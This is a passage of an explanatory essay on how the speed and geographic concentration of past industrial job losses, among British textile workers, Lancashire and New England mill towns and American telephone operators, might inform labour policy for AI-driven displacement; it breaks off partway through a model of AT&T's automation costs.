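# Speed and geographic concentration of job loss: past industrial collapses as a guide to AI transition policy

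## Speed, concentration and specific skills: what is being compared

Jobs disappear every year in every industrial economy, and most shrinking trades do little lasting harm to their workers. A few trades have shrunk much faster, losing a large share of their jobs, and sometimes nearly all of them, within one or two decades. This happened to textile workers, telephone operators, typesetters, coal miners, Swiss watchmakers and, less completely, American factory workers after 2000. Some of these collapses left workers or whole towns worse off for decades, while others did little lasting damage. Why the outcomes differed so much is now a practical question as well as a historical one, because artificial intelligence may displace many people from office and professional work.

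Governments have some experience with the problem, most of it discouraging. In *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, Leibenluft (2026) observes that American officials and AI companies already cite an old programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports as a model, often without asking how well it worked. Leibenluft describes the losses such programmes are meant to address as significant, persistent and concentrated in a group identifiable by industry, occupation or location. Speed probably belongs in that description too, since losing the same number of jobs can do far more harm over five years than over thirty.

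### Workers, skills and places

Displacement means losing a job because the work has disappeared, not through the worker's conduct or choice. Attrition means that people retire or leave of their own accord and the employer does not replace them. Both can reduce headcount by the same amount, but attrition is gentler on workers. *Labor market flows in the cross section and over time* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2011) cites survey evidence that about 90% of laid-off American workers go into unemployment, compared with fewer than 20% of those who quit.

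A specific skill is one that earns much more in one occupation or industry than anywhere else. A typesetter's speed at the keyboard of a casting machine was worth a good wage in a newspaper's composing room and very little outside it. *The Two Faces of Worker Specialization* (Bárány and Holzheu, 2025) finds in American and French data that displaced workers with unusual skill sets take longer to find work, because few suitable jobs exist, but earn more once they find it. The higher pay depends on some employer still wanting the skill, and there may be no such employer when a whole trade collapses.

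Incumbent workers are the people already in a trade when the shock arrives. New entrants are the young people who would have joined it later and now have to start elsewhere, usually with less to lose. The distinction matters when reading recovery statistics, because total employment in a region can recover even if its incumbents do not. Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues, in a chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, studied regions exposed to cheap imports from China and from Central and Eastern Europe after 2000. Total employment in those regions eventually recovered in Western Europe and the United States, but mostly different people held the new jobs. Moves by workers from manufacturing into other industries accounted for less than 15% of the fall in manufacturing employment. Older workers left, often for good, and younger ones began their careers in other sectors.

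The unit that matters is the local labour market, an area within which most residents both live and work. "Town" is only a loose term for it. Barreto and colleagues use commuting zones, which statisticians draw from records of where people live and work, or small administrative areas such as French *départements* and Italian provinces. A municipal boundary would often be too narrow, because a mine closure also puts people out of work in the villages where the miners lived.

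### How speed turns attrition into displacement

A hypothetical example shows why speed matters. A trade of 10,000 workers that loses 6% of them a year to retirement and voluntary exits would lose 600 people in the first year. If the amount of work fell by 4% that year, employers would need 400 fewer workers, so they could avoid layoffs and still hire 200 newcomers. If the work fell by 15%, they would need 1,500 fewer workers and would lay off 900 in addition to the 600 who left voluntarily or retired.

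In general, if work falls at a yearly rate *d* and attrition runs at a rate *a*, employers displace a share *d* − *a* of the workforce each year, or zero if attrition is larger. If work falls 15% a year, the trade shrinks to about 4,400 jobs after five years, and employers displace about 3,300 people along the way. If it falls 4% a year, the trade takes about twenty years to reach the same size, and employers displace no one. Would-be entrants still lose openings under the slower decline, because employers hire only 200 replacements in the first year instead of 600.

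*What's behind occupational separations?* (Andrew O'Bar, US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2019) projects that an average of 4.7% of workers would leave the labour force and 6.4% would change occupation each year in 2016–26. Together that is about 11%, nearly double the illustrative 6%. The rates vary a lot by age. In the paper's example, a woman with a bachelor's degree in a health-care occupation, the two yearly probabilities add up to about 8% in her early twenties, 3% in her late forties and 6.6% in her early sixties. A trade made up mostly of mid-career workers has little natural turnover, and turnover in a trade that stops hiring will fall towards that level as its youngest and most mobile members leave.

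Attrition is still enough to absorb the job losses in most shrinking occupations. According to BLS's *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions*, projected departures from these occupations exceed the projected fall in employment, so openings for new workers remain. The exceptions are the rare occupations in very rapid decline, which are the kind involved in a collapse.

The rule of thumb also assumes that people keep leaving at the usual rate, which they may not. Davis and colleagues studied how employers shrink by combining two American data sets, one of them a monthly survey of about 16,000 workplaces. Quits made up a larger share of departures at workplaces that shrank by less than 20% in a quarter than at those that shrank faster. Layoffs dominated there because quits topped out at about 20% of the workforce per quarter. Workers do quit failing employers more often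 than healthy ones, which reduces the need for layoffs, but only while there are other jobs to go to. Among workplaces shrinking equally fast, quit rates were several percentage points lower in the deep recession of 2008–09 than in the good year of 2006.

Attrition absorbs fewer job cuts when other employers have stopped hiring, which is when workers most need it. In the illustration, the 6% attrition might consist of 2% who retire and 4% who quit. If quits fall by half, attrition drops to 4%, and the number displaced in the first year of the 15% decline rises from 900 to 1,100. If quits fall by three-quarters, attrition drops to 3%, and even the mild 4% decline now displaces 100 people.

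Attrition is also spread across a whole trade, but when a mill shuts, everyone in it loses a job on the same day, whatever the industry's retirement rate. Employers' habits also differ between countries. Davis and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research on France, where even shrinking workplaces adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people.

### Measuring concentration

Barreto and colleagues measure how specialised a region is with the Krugman index, which compares the region's mix of industries with the country's:

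$$K_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |s_{rj} - s_j|$$

Here $s_{rj}$ is the share of region *r*'s workers employed in industry *j*, and $s_j$ is that industry's share of national employment. The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between these two shares across all industries. The sum is halved because shares above the national level in some industries are offset by shares below it in others, so each deviation is counted twice. Zero means that the region has the same mix of industries as the country, and values near one mean almost complete specialisation.

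The OECD chapter gives an example. Suppose the industries in which a region specialises employ 40% of its workers and 20% of workers in the rest of the country. All other industries then employ 60% in the region and 80% elsewhere. The index is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2, so a fifth of the region's workers would have to change industry to give it the same mix as the rest of the country. Barreto and colleagues find an average of about 0.2 across their countries and regions. The index reaches around 0.5 or more in the most specialised regions.

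An average of 0.2 is modest and suggests that most places have a fair spread of employers. The danger is in the few places that score much higher. A town where half the jobs are in an industry that employs 1% of the national workforce would score at least 0.49. Because the index measures concentration by industry, it can also miss an occupation spread across many industries, such as secretarial work, even where many people make their living from that one skill.

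The index also doesn't measure how few places a trade occupies, which is separate from how much a place depends on the trade. If all 10,000 workers in a trade are in one city with a million jobs, the trade could hardly be more concentrated, but the city would lose only 1% of its jobs if the trade disappeared. If a trade's 500,000 workers are spread evenly over 100 towns with 10,000 jobs each, no town has more than 1% of the trade, but every town would lose half its jobs if it disappeared. Geographic concentration in the full sense means that a trade's jobs are in a few places and dominate employment there, as watchmaking did in parts of the Swiss Jura.

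### Why speed and concentration may compound each other

Displaced workers who live near each other compete for the same vacancies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3% of jobs in any area are vacant. If 900 people lose their jobs in a city with a million jobs, there are 30,000 vacancies, but in a town with 10,000 jobs there are only 300. Even in the town, all 900 might find work as vacancies come up if the losses are spread over ten years, but they cannot if the losses all happen in one year. Training courses and advisers can run short in the same way. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models retraining as a system of limited capacity, in which each additional displaced worker lengthens the queue for everybody else.

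Specific skills make the local job shortage worse. Macaluso (2025), in *Skill Remoteness and Post-layoff Labor Market Outcomes*, measures how much a worker's last job differs from the other jobs in the same local labour market. Workers with greater "local skill remoteness" later earn less and are more likely to move to another area. In an earlier version, Macaluso (2023) estimated the earnings gap between workers above and below median remoteness at more than $10,000 over four years. Because remoteness depends on the place as well as the worker, the same welder could find many similar jobs in one city and few in another. Hansbrough reports in a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that skill-remote jobs made up 60.3% of the jobs destroyed in recessions, compared with 46.6% of those destroyed in booms.

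A large factory closure also eliminates jobs outside the trade, because factories buy from local suppliers and their workers spend wages in local shops. The people who lose those jobs then compete with the former factory workers for new ones. House prices are likely to fall too, as people leave and few arrive. If they do, families with most of their savings in their homes lose wealth just when their income has dropped, and find it harder to move to a more expensive area. All of this weakens adaptive capacity, a worker's ability to cope with displacement, which depends on savings, age, transferable skills and local job openings.

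Many people leave the local workforce after a mass layoff. In *Locate Your Nearest Exit*, Foote, Grosz and Stevens find that changes in migration, retirement and enrolment in disability insurance together account for over half of the fall in the local labour force after a mass layoff in the United States.

However, one study appears to show that geographic concentration helps displaced workers. In *The mobility of displaced workers*, Neffke, Otto and Hidalgo (2018) followed people who lost their jobs when German workplaces closed. About a fifth did not return to jobs covered by social security within three years, and of those who did, about two-thirds had left their old industry and a third had left their region. But workers whose old industry was large locally had smaller earnings losses and returned to work sooner. This makes sense if one plant closes while its neighbours carry on, because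 the neighbours can hire people who already know the work. The benefit should disappear when the neighbours are closing too, so on this reading a cluster of similar employers leaves workers exposed if the whole industry fails.

### Limits of the comparison

Historians picked the best-known cases because the industries collapsed, so these cases can show how lasting damage comes about but are a poor guide to how often it happens. There are also only about half a dozen of them, too few to separate the effect of speed from that of concentration or skill. Barreto and colleagues describe related OECD work that is less selective and more reassuring. It mapped places under pressure from industrial restructuring in six countries between 1975 and 2023. Three-quarters of the places saw employment or productivity decline, but more than half proved resilient or recovered within a decade.

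Researchers can make better comparisons within a single episode, often with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in an outcome among people or places affected by a shock with the change over the same period among similar people or places that were not affected. If earnings fell by 20% in the first group and by 5% in the second, the estimated effect is a loss of 15 percentage points. The estimate depends on the assumption that the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the shock.

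The causes of job loss also differed. Machines displaced telephone operators and typesetters, imports displaced many American factory workers, and cheaper fuels took customers away from coal. A machine that lowers the price of a product can raise demand for it and create other jobs nearby, whereas imports move production abroad. A policy that helped workers displaced by one cause may therefore not help those displaced by another.

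The support on offer also differed. Workers lose more when their health insurance is tied to their job, as Leibenluft notes of the United States. Some governments have offered adjustment assistance, which provides income support, retraining and relocation help only to workers displaced by a named cause. Some have offered wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one. Others have relied on short-time work, in which employees work fewer hours and public insurance replaces part of their lost pay. Place-based policy directs help to an area, for instance through subsidies to local employers, infrastructure or new public institutions. Some industries also recovered partly by moving to a different product, price range or market. Any of these may have contributed to an outcome that seems to result from a slow decline or a town's diverse economy.

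The last difficulty concerns AI itself. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that earlier automation arrived gradually enough, over four decades, for the labour market to absorb roughly two-thirds of the shift in labour demand. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) describe the past effects of technology on occupations as "gradual, not sudden", and assume that this will continue. They add that the historical relationships behind the projections are unlikely to hold if technology advances much faster than before.

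## Textile workers and cotton towns, 1780–1965

Machines displaced two large groups of British textile workers during the Industrial Revolution: hand spinners and handloom weavers. The spinners lived all over the country, and most were women who spun at home between other jobs. The weavers lived mainly in certain districts, especially Lancashire, and whole families often depended on the loom. A century later Lancashire's factory workers faced the collapse of their industry too, but by then governments were more willing to intervene.

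### Hand spinners

Spinning, the twisting of raw fibre into yarn, was probably the largest source of work in Britain after farming. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, spun by hand around 1770. Merchants supplied the fibre and paid by the piece, and women could leave their wheels at harvest time and return to them in winter. The estimate is uncertain because few of these women had a recorded occupation. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, used fibre supplies to estimate that Britain may have needed the equivalent of more than 500,000 full-time spinners by 1750.

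*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) cites estimates that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours after Samuel Crompton introduced his spinning mule in 1780, and 300 hours with power-assisted mules around 1795. Demand for yarn could not plausibly have grown enough to keep all the hand spinners at work. Cotton spinning was mechanised first because cotton was the easiest fibre to mechanise, and wool and flax followed, so hand spinning took several decades to disappear.

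No one collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider uses more than 200 written sources, including an 1834 survey of parishes by the Poor Law Commission, which was investigating relief for the poor. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Some of those places had also appeared in a survey around 1770, when all of them had work available and more than 40% had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, and half had only little or irregular work for women. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the machines, since farmers in the arable counties were also hiring fewer women, but several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

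Factory jobs replaced little of the lost hand spinning work. Even in 1851, factory spinning employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of the workers were men and boys. The early mills paid perhaps twice what a hand spinner had earned, but they were beside rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire and had few jobs for men, so a farm labourer's family in Suffolk could hardly move there for the wife's wage. Many families turned to parish relief, and women who had earned their own money came to depend on husbands whose pay had not risen enough to make up for the loss.

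The job losses therefore still did harm, even though they were spread over the whole country. The spread may have made them easier to ignore, because there was no ruined spinning town to visit. Parliament investigated distress among Lancashire spinners in 1780, and the government did nothing.

### Handloom weavers: pay fell before numbers did

All the new yarn needed weaving, and until the 1810s people wove nearly all of it by hand. Weaving cotton paid so well between about 1780 and 1800 that thousands took it up, including many former spinners. The economic historian Robert Allen argued in 2018 that handloom weavers' high earnings helped end their prosperity by making even a mediocre power loom worth developing.

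Pay then collapsed while the number of weavers went on rising. Acemoglu and Johnson give the following figures for cotton, with weekly pay in old pence (12 to the shilling):

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay | Factory workers' weekly pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | 121 | almost none |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | – | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 124 | 14,150 |
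| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 75 (in 1830) | – | 100,000 |

A weaver earned twice as much as a factory worker in 1806 but about a fifth less in 1820. Adjusted for prices, weavers' pay fell by more than half in those fourteen years. These figures are averages for people paid by the piece, whose output varied a lot. Much of the other evidence comes from inquiries that the weavers petitioned for, so they had some reason to exaggerate. But observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

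Overcrowding in the trade and the wartime loss of export markets seem to explain the early fall in handloom weavers' pay better than the power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson consider the main cause of the collapse. There was one power loom for every 88 handloom weavers in 1813 and one for every 17 in 1820, and the earliest models worked hardly faster than a handloom. The power loom mattered more in the 1820s, when it improved so much that a boy minding two of them could do up to fifteen times the work of a weaver at home. By then, any recovery in handloom pay would only have encouraged manufacturers to switch to power looms sooner.

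### Why weavers stayed and others joined them

Some historians put the weavers' persistence down to pride. David Landes wrote of their obstinacy, and E. P. Thompson described the life they would have given up, in which a family worked together at home, chose its own hours, and talked and sang at the looms. Weavers who entered a mill had to take orders and lost status.

Handloom weavers also had almost no other work to move to. Cotton factories added fewer than 20,000 workers of all kinds between 1813 and 1820, while the number of handloom weavers rose by 28,000. Mill owners preferred to staff their weaving sheds with women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control than grown men. In 1827 a parliamentary committee on emigration reported, in a passage reprinted in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (2017), that other trades were too full to take the weavers. It saw little hope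 that a revival of trade would bring their work back. Pride no doubt kept some men at the loom, but the shortage of other jobs probably mattered more. Weavers began to leave in larger numbers once factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts.

It is harder to explain why new workers kept entering weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one passage and say in another that the trade needed little skill. Both descriptions fit some weavers, since fancy cloth took years to master but plain cotton was easy to learn. Plain weaving also needed little money to start and could be done at home, so it attracted people with few alternatives, including migrants from Ireland. Weavers also taught their own children, and Edward Baines, a member of Parliament, complained in 1835 that this added to their competition. But a family short of food needed money that week,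 which a child could earn at a second loom but not in an apprenticeship elsewhere.

Attrition could have shrunk the trade considerably if new weavers had stopped entering it. By a rough calculation, if 6% of the 240,000 weavers had left each year after 1820 and nobody had replaced them, about 120,000 would have remained by 1831. The total actually hardly changed, which at that rate implies some 14,000 new weavers a year.

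Low pay also prolonged handloom weaving. An investigator quoted in William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* observed that power looms could already make many of the fabrics still woven by hand, and that only the "exceedingly low rate of wages" kept that work on the handloom.

### What the weavers asked for and what Parliament refused

For about thirty years the weavers' main request was a legal minimum wage. George Rose, a minister, proposed one in 1808 that would set a rate for each piece of cloth and apply only in the places that had petitioned. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that both masters and men wanted it but that he was not convinced it was right. Davies Giddy replied that high pay had drawn too many people into weaving and that a guaranteed minimum would lead parents to raise even more children as weavers. The Chancellor of the Exchequer said it would create no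 extra work and that employers would keep only the best workmen. Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer, blamed the closing of foreign markets. Rose withdrew the proposal, and when Lancashire weavers petitioned again in 1809, Giddy opposed them on principle.

Some employers supported regulation. Cunningham explains in *The Industrial Revolution* that small masters with little capital were the main price-cutters, and that many other employers would have welcomed a minimum wage. In 1834, petitioners from Bolton asked the Commons to inquire into the distress and suggested local boards as one remedy. Hansard records that 10,000 people signed one petition and 45 manufacturers signed another.

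A select committee then recommended a way of regulating wages, and John Maxwell asked leave to bring in a bill in 1835. The debate, in Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, sets out each side's case most fully. Maxwell said that farming already had too many labourers and that trade unions were keeping weavers out of other crafts. He argued that weavers should have protection because landowners had a tariff on imported corn. Charles Poulett Thomson, President of the Board of Trade, answered for the government that a wage law would make things worse and that even debating one encouraged a delusion. Another opponent pointed to the silk weavers of Spitalfields in London, whose wages magistrates had regulated by law. They had been paid about 50% more than weavers in Manchester for some silks, and much of the work had moved away. The House refused leave by 129 votes to 41.

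The Spitalfields example was a serious objection to a local minimum wage, and a national one would still have left handloom cloth competing with the power loom, but neither problem was a reason not to help weavers directly. William Gillon reminded the House that it had just voted £20 million to compensate slave owners in the West Indies and invited the government to propose the same sum for the weavers. Nobody took up his suggestion. The critic of the Spitalfields law suggested training weavers in design, since French weavers with good taste earned more. This early proposal for repositioning would have suited silk better than plain cotton.

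State help with moving sometimes went to people other than the weavers. Members of Parliament told the weavers to take factory jobs, but Hansard reports Charles Hindley's complaint in December 1837 that government agents were arranging mill jobs for farm labourers under contract. Weavers who applied at the same mills were not hired.

In July 1837 Maxwell called for a royal commission, and the House agreed to one over Thomson's objection, recorded in Hansard, that it would raise false hopes. The economist Nassau Senior largely wrote the commission's final report, published in 1841. The report argued that too many people were competing for too little work, that no law could raise their pay while this lasted, and that the weavers should leave the trade and keep their children out of it. It favoured free trade in corn and better schooling over any subsidy. One commissioner, quoted in *The Industrial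 Revolution*, thought that anyone who wished the weavers well should advise them to take up other work and help them to do it. Weavers were often given this advice but received very little help in following it.

In *The Industrial Revolution*, Cunningham later judged the refusal sound because the trade was already doomed. That is a fair argument against preserving the trade, but it does not account for the workers who could not leave. W. E. Hickson, who took part in the inquiry, believed the young men were earning better wages or leaving the trade. He pitied the old, who had waited for better times until their sight and limbs failed and their children had gone. The number of handloom cotton weavers collapsed some thirty years after their pay did, and by 1850 only about 40,000 were left.

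### Lancashire after 1920: moving the workers or moving the work

The power loom made Lancashire the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth. Shortly before the First World War, its mills employed around 620,000 people and exported about 7 billion yards of cloth a year, over two-fifths of it to India. By 1938 exports had fallen below 1.5 billion yards. India had built its own mills and raised tariffs, and Japan had taken many of the other markets.

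Employment fell to under 400,000 over the same period. The decline averaged about 2% a year over twenty-five years, slow enough that attrition could in principle have absorbed it. But exports roughly halved between 1929 and 1931, and the damage was worst in weaving towns such as Blackburn, which had specialised in cloth for India. More than two-fifths of Blackburn's insured workers were unemployed in 1931. Many mills put workers on short time, which spread the remaining work around but also kept people attached to an industry that would never again have enough work for them all.

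British governments tried two opposite remedies for places like this. The first was to move workers to jobs. In 1928 ministers set up the Industrial Transference Board, mainly with coal miners in mind, to help people leave depressed areas for the Midlands and the South. The state paid fares and lodging allowances and ran training centres, some of which prepared girls and women for domestic service. The Board opposed relief works in the depressed areas because it thought they would encourage men to stay where they had no future.

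Perhaps 200,000 people moved under these schemes over the next decade, though many later went home. Transfers fell in the slump of the early 1930s, when the receiving towns had unemployed workers of their own. Young people were the most likely to go, so the places they left had older populations and fewer ratepayers to support them. Cotton towns had the added difficulty that most cotton workers were women, and in many families husband and wife both worked. A job for one of them in Coventry might mean giving up the other's wage in Burnley.

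The alternative was to take work to the workers. The Special Areas Act of 1934 appointed two commissioners with an initial £2 million to spend in South Wales, the North East, West Cumberland and central Scotland. Ministers left Lancashire off the list. At first the commissioners could not subsidise firms run for profit, which ruled out the most obvious way of creating jobs. They did build trading estates with factories ready to rent, including Team Valley near Gateshead and Treforest in South Wales. Rearmament reduced unemployment far more than the estates, which by 1939 employed a little over 10,000 people in areas that had had several hundred thousand unemployed.

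Neither moving workers to jobs nor moving jobs to workers had much effect in the 1930s, partly because there were too few jobs anywhere in Britain. Conditions were much better after 1945. The Distribution of Industry Act of that year let the government build factories and lend to firms in what it now called Development Areas, and officials could refuse permission for large factories elsewhere. These areas had around a fifth of the population but received about half of all new industrial building in 1945–47. The north-east Lancashire weaving district joined the list only in 1953. By then it had already gained some engineering and electrical work, partly because of the war. Mullard, for example, had made radio valves in Blackburn since 1938. It is hard to say how many of these jobs would have come anyway in a booming economy, and later evaluations of regional subsidies faced the same problem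 with better data.

### The Cotton Industry Act of 1959

The cotton industry revived briefly after the war while its competitors were still recovering. The government needed exports and urged people to return to the mills. When the boom ended in 1951–52, Lancashire again had more workers and machines than its markets could support. In 1958 Britain imported more cotton cloth than it exported.

The Cotton Industry Act of 1959 paid firms to scrap machinery. The Treasury paid two-thirds of the compensation, and a levy on the surviving firms covered the rest. Firms that stayed in business could also claim a quarter of the cost of new equipment. The theory was that surplus capacity was forcing prices down and discouraging investment, so a smaller industry with modern machines could compete. Owners readily scrapped about half the spindles and two-fifths of the looms, many of which were already idle,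 but they invested less than ministers had hoped because imports kept rising and few owners were confident of the future.

Displaced workers also received redundancy payments, which the industry financed through its levy. Employers and unions agreed that the payments would rise with age and length of service. Such payments were unusual in Britain, which had no general right to redundancy pay until 1965. But the sums were modest, the Act provided no retraining, and the public money went to the owners of machines.

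When these workers lost their jobs, unemployment in Britain was around 2%, and many could find work in engineering, shops or offices. Older people and married women often stopped working without registering as unemployed, so the official figures understate the loss, much as they would have for the hand spinners. Meanwhile, mills that had installed expensive machines ran them through the night, and many recruited men from Pakistan and India to work the night shifts. For the second time in Lancashire's history, newcomers were entering a textile trade while others were leaving it. Many of these newcomers lost their jobs when the mills closed in the following decades.

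### New England and Lowell's second collapse

New England's mill towns lost their industry a little earlier, to mills in the American South that paid lower wages and had newer machinery. After 1920 the northern companies closed or moved one after another. Because the competition was domestic, the towns could not argue for a change in tariffs or wait for a foreign boycott to end.

Manchester, New Hampshire, had depended on one very large firm, the Amoskeag company, which went bankrupt in the mid-1930s. Local businessmen raised $5 million, bought the mills and rented space in them to many smaller employers. Lowell, Massachusetts, had no comparable recovery for decades. Its population fell from about 113,000 in 1920 to 92,000 in 1980, and unemployment passed 10% in the mid-1970s.

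Lowell then acquired a new dominant employer, Wang Laboratories, which made word processors and office computers. Wang moved its headquarters there in the late 1970s and built three office towers. Public money helped to renovate the old centre, part of which became a national historical park in 1978. By the late 1980s unemployment was very low and politicians were holding Lowell up as a model for other industrial cities. But by then cheap personal computers could do most of what Wang's machines did. The company cut thousands of jobs and filed for bankruptcy in 1992, and local unemployment rose back to around 10%. The towers, which had cost about $60 million to build, sold at auction in 1994 for $525,000.

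Lowell had replaced one concentrated industry with another, which lasted less than twenty years. This supports Manchester's approach of seeking many tenants, although a city with high unemployment can hardly turn away a large employer, and Wang did bring a decade of good wages. The second collapse was also shorter. Several companies had taken over the towers by the end of the 1990s, helped by a strong economy around Boston. The towers suited almost any office business, so they were much easier to reuse than a cotton mill full of looms.

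None of this came in time for the textile workers. Someone who lost a mill job at 40 in 1926 would have been about 90 when Wang Laboratories moved to Lowell. The city's population did not pass its 1920 level again until the 2020 census, after decades of immigration, much of it from Cambodia.

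## Telephone operators and typesetters, 1920–1990

Blackburn and Lowell suffered as whole towns because so many of their people worked in one industry. Telephone operators and typesetters worked in almost every American city but held only a small share of the jobs in each, so machines could take over their work without ruining a town. Any lasting harm fell on the workers themselves. Turnover was much higher among operators, most of whom were young women who stayed for a few years. Most typesetters were men who had served a long apprenticeship and expected to remain until they retired.

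### Mechanical switching, one city at a time

An operator sat at a switchboard, asked callers whom they wanted and plugged a wire into the right socket. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine to connect calls without an operator. In later versions, the caller turned a dial that sent electrical pulses to the telephone exchange, where they moved switches to join the two lines. Exchanges still needed operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

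AT&T provided most American telephone service through regional subsidiaries, and by the early 1920s it employed more people than any other company in the country. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Each exchange needed two or three years of preparation, but the changeover, known as a cutover, took only a few minutes. The share of AT&T's telephones with dials reached 32% by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

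Because the cutovers were sudden, economists can date the shock in each city precisely. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, collected the dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and combined them with complete American census records for 1910 to 1940. They focused on 2,845 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920, which usually changed over all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover before the 1940 census.

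AT&T often automated the telephone exchanges of similar cities years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, was automated in December 1924, but Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, was not automated until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in young women's employment in automated cities with changes in cities that still had manual exchanges. They adjusted for population because larger cities tended to be automated first. They also adjusted for expected job growth, in case AT&T had automated first in places where other employers were hiring, and the results did not change.

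### Young women who would have become operators

In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. AT&T recruited operators almost entirely from this group and hired no Black operators until after 1940. When a city switched to dial service, its number of young operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. This eliminated nearly 2% of the group's jobs, but the loss of openings was much larger because turnover was high. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the switch to dial may have closed off an entry-level job for 10% to 15% of women in the most affected generations.

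These women nevertheless found work about as often as before. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who had jobs rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points after a cutover, although the share working as telephone operators fell by 0.66 points. Restaurants and offices took on most of the difference:

| Change in share of working young women (percentage points) | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
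|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Typists earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less, so the typical pay of the occupations the youngest women entered fell by about 2%. It barely changed for women in their early twenties.

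The 95% confidence interval for the total employment estimate runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so it includes a loss as large as the fall in operator jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no general fall in young women's wages, but their wage estimates were too imprecise to rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

Other employers seem to have found new work for the women the telephone company no longer hired. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as when a doctor hired a stenographer to write up patients' notes. Cheaper telephone service probably does not explain this growth, because rates usually rose after a cutover. An earlier version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), also found more newspaper advertisements for these substitute jobs.

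Cutovers did reduce young women's employment in the cities that suffered most in the Great Depression, and places dominated by manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also adjusted less well. The good average result therefore depended on other employers wanting the same workers. Office work was expanding in the 1920s, but clerical jobs are now among those most exposed to AI.

### The operators who lost their jobs

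Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most took a new surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to profiles of their ancestors. They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, and weighted the sample to resemble operators in general. To separate the effect of a cutover from other changes in the city, they matched most of the operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

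Ten years later, operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators in the telephone industry. Because few women stayed in the job for ten years anyway, this means the cutovers removed roughly a third of those who would otherwise have stayed.

Operators over 25 in cities with a cutover were about 7 percentage points less likely than similar operators in other cities to have any job ten years later. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Among operators of all ages who were still working, a cutover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points, and their occupations typically paid about 5% less than those of operators in cities without a cutover. These pay figures are based on what women in each occupation usually earned in 1940, so they leave out any pay cut a woman took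 within her occupation. They also leave out unemployment between censuses.

Feigenbaum and Gross cite a federal survey, published in 1933, which found that of 78 operators displaced in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs in other industries. The other 27 were in neither group. Many had spent time out of work and then earned less than before.

According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article in an encyclopedia of engineering history, many operators moved to switchboards in office buildings and others quit to marry or have children. Census evidence gives little support to either claim. Cutovers hardly increased the number of former operators on private switchboards, and they had no clear effect on marriage except perhaps among older single women.

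A popular story at the time, however, was that displaced operators would leave work to marry. *Adjusting to Automation*, Feigenbaum's essay for the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, describes an Indianapolis newspaper that in 1925 reassured readers about 250 displaced operators by reporting that 25 of them would soon be married. Telephone companies asked local businesses to look out for vacancies, and AT&T talked of retraining, but few operators moved to other jobs in the industry. Government offered nothing specific. As late as 1956, a congressional report on automation mainly recommended, in Feigenbaum's summary, hoping that the economy would grow fast enough to absorb displaced workers.

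### Why AT&T needed until 1978

Pacific Bell, an AT&T subsidiary, closed the system's last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978, almost ninety years after Strowger invented his automatic switch. The Bell companies were reluctant to adopt it at first. Strowger offered it to them and received no reply, according to a history published by the Richmond Fed, and Bell managers thought that human operators gave more flexible service and spared customers from having to dial. Early automatic equipment was also no cheaper or better than a good operator.

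*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) argues that AT&T could not automate call connection without changing other parts of its business. Operators also timed calls and wrote the tickets used for billing. Callers in large cities gave an exchange name and four digits, so engineers had to put letters on the dial before callers could use it. The company also had to replace telephones and directories, teach customers to dial and persuade regulators to approve new rates.

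In their model, automating a task lowers the cost of each activity that uses it by α/2, and using the same method, manual or automatic, for two connected tasks saves a further β. A firm that automates only the central task gains α/2 but loses β. This pays only if α/2 is greater than β and the savings cover the cost of the machine. Otherwise the firm must change everything together or wait for better equipment.

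Size explains much of the remaining delay. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make over a billion. If each possible connection costs *c* to serve by hand and *c′* by machine, automation saves roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c-c')N^2$$

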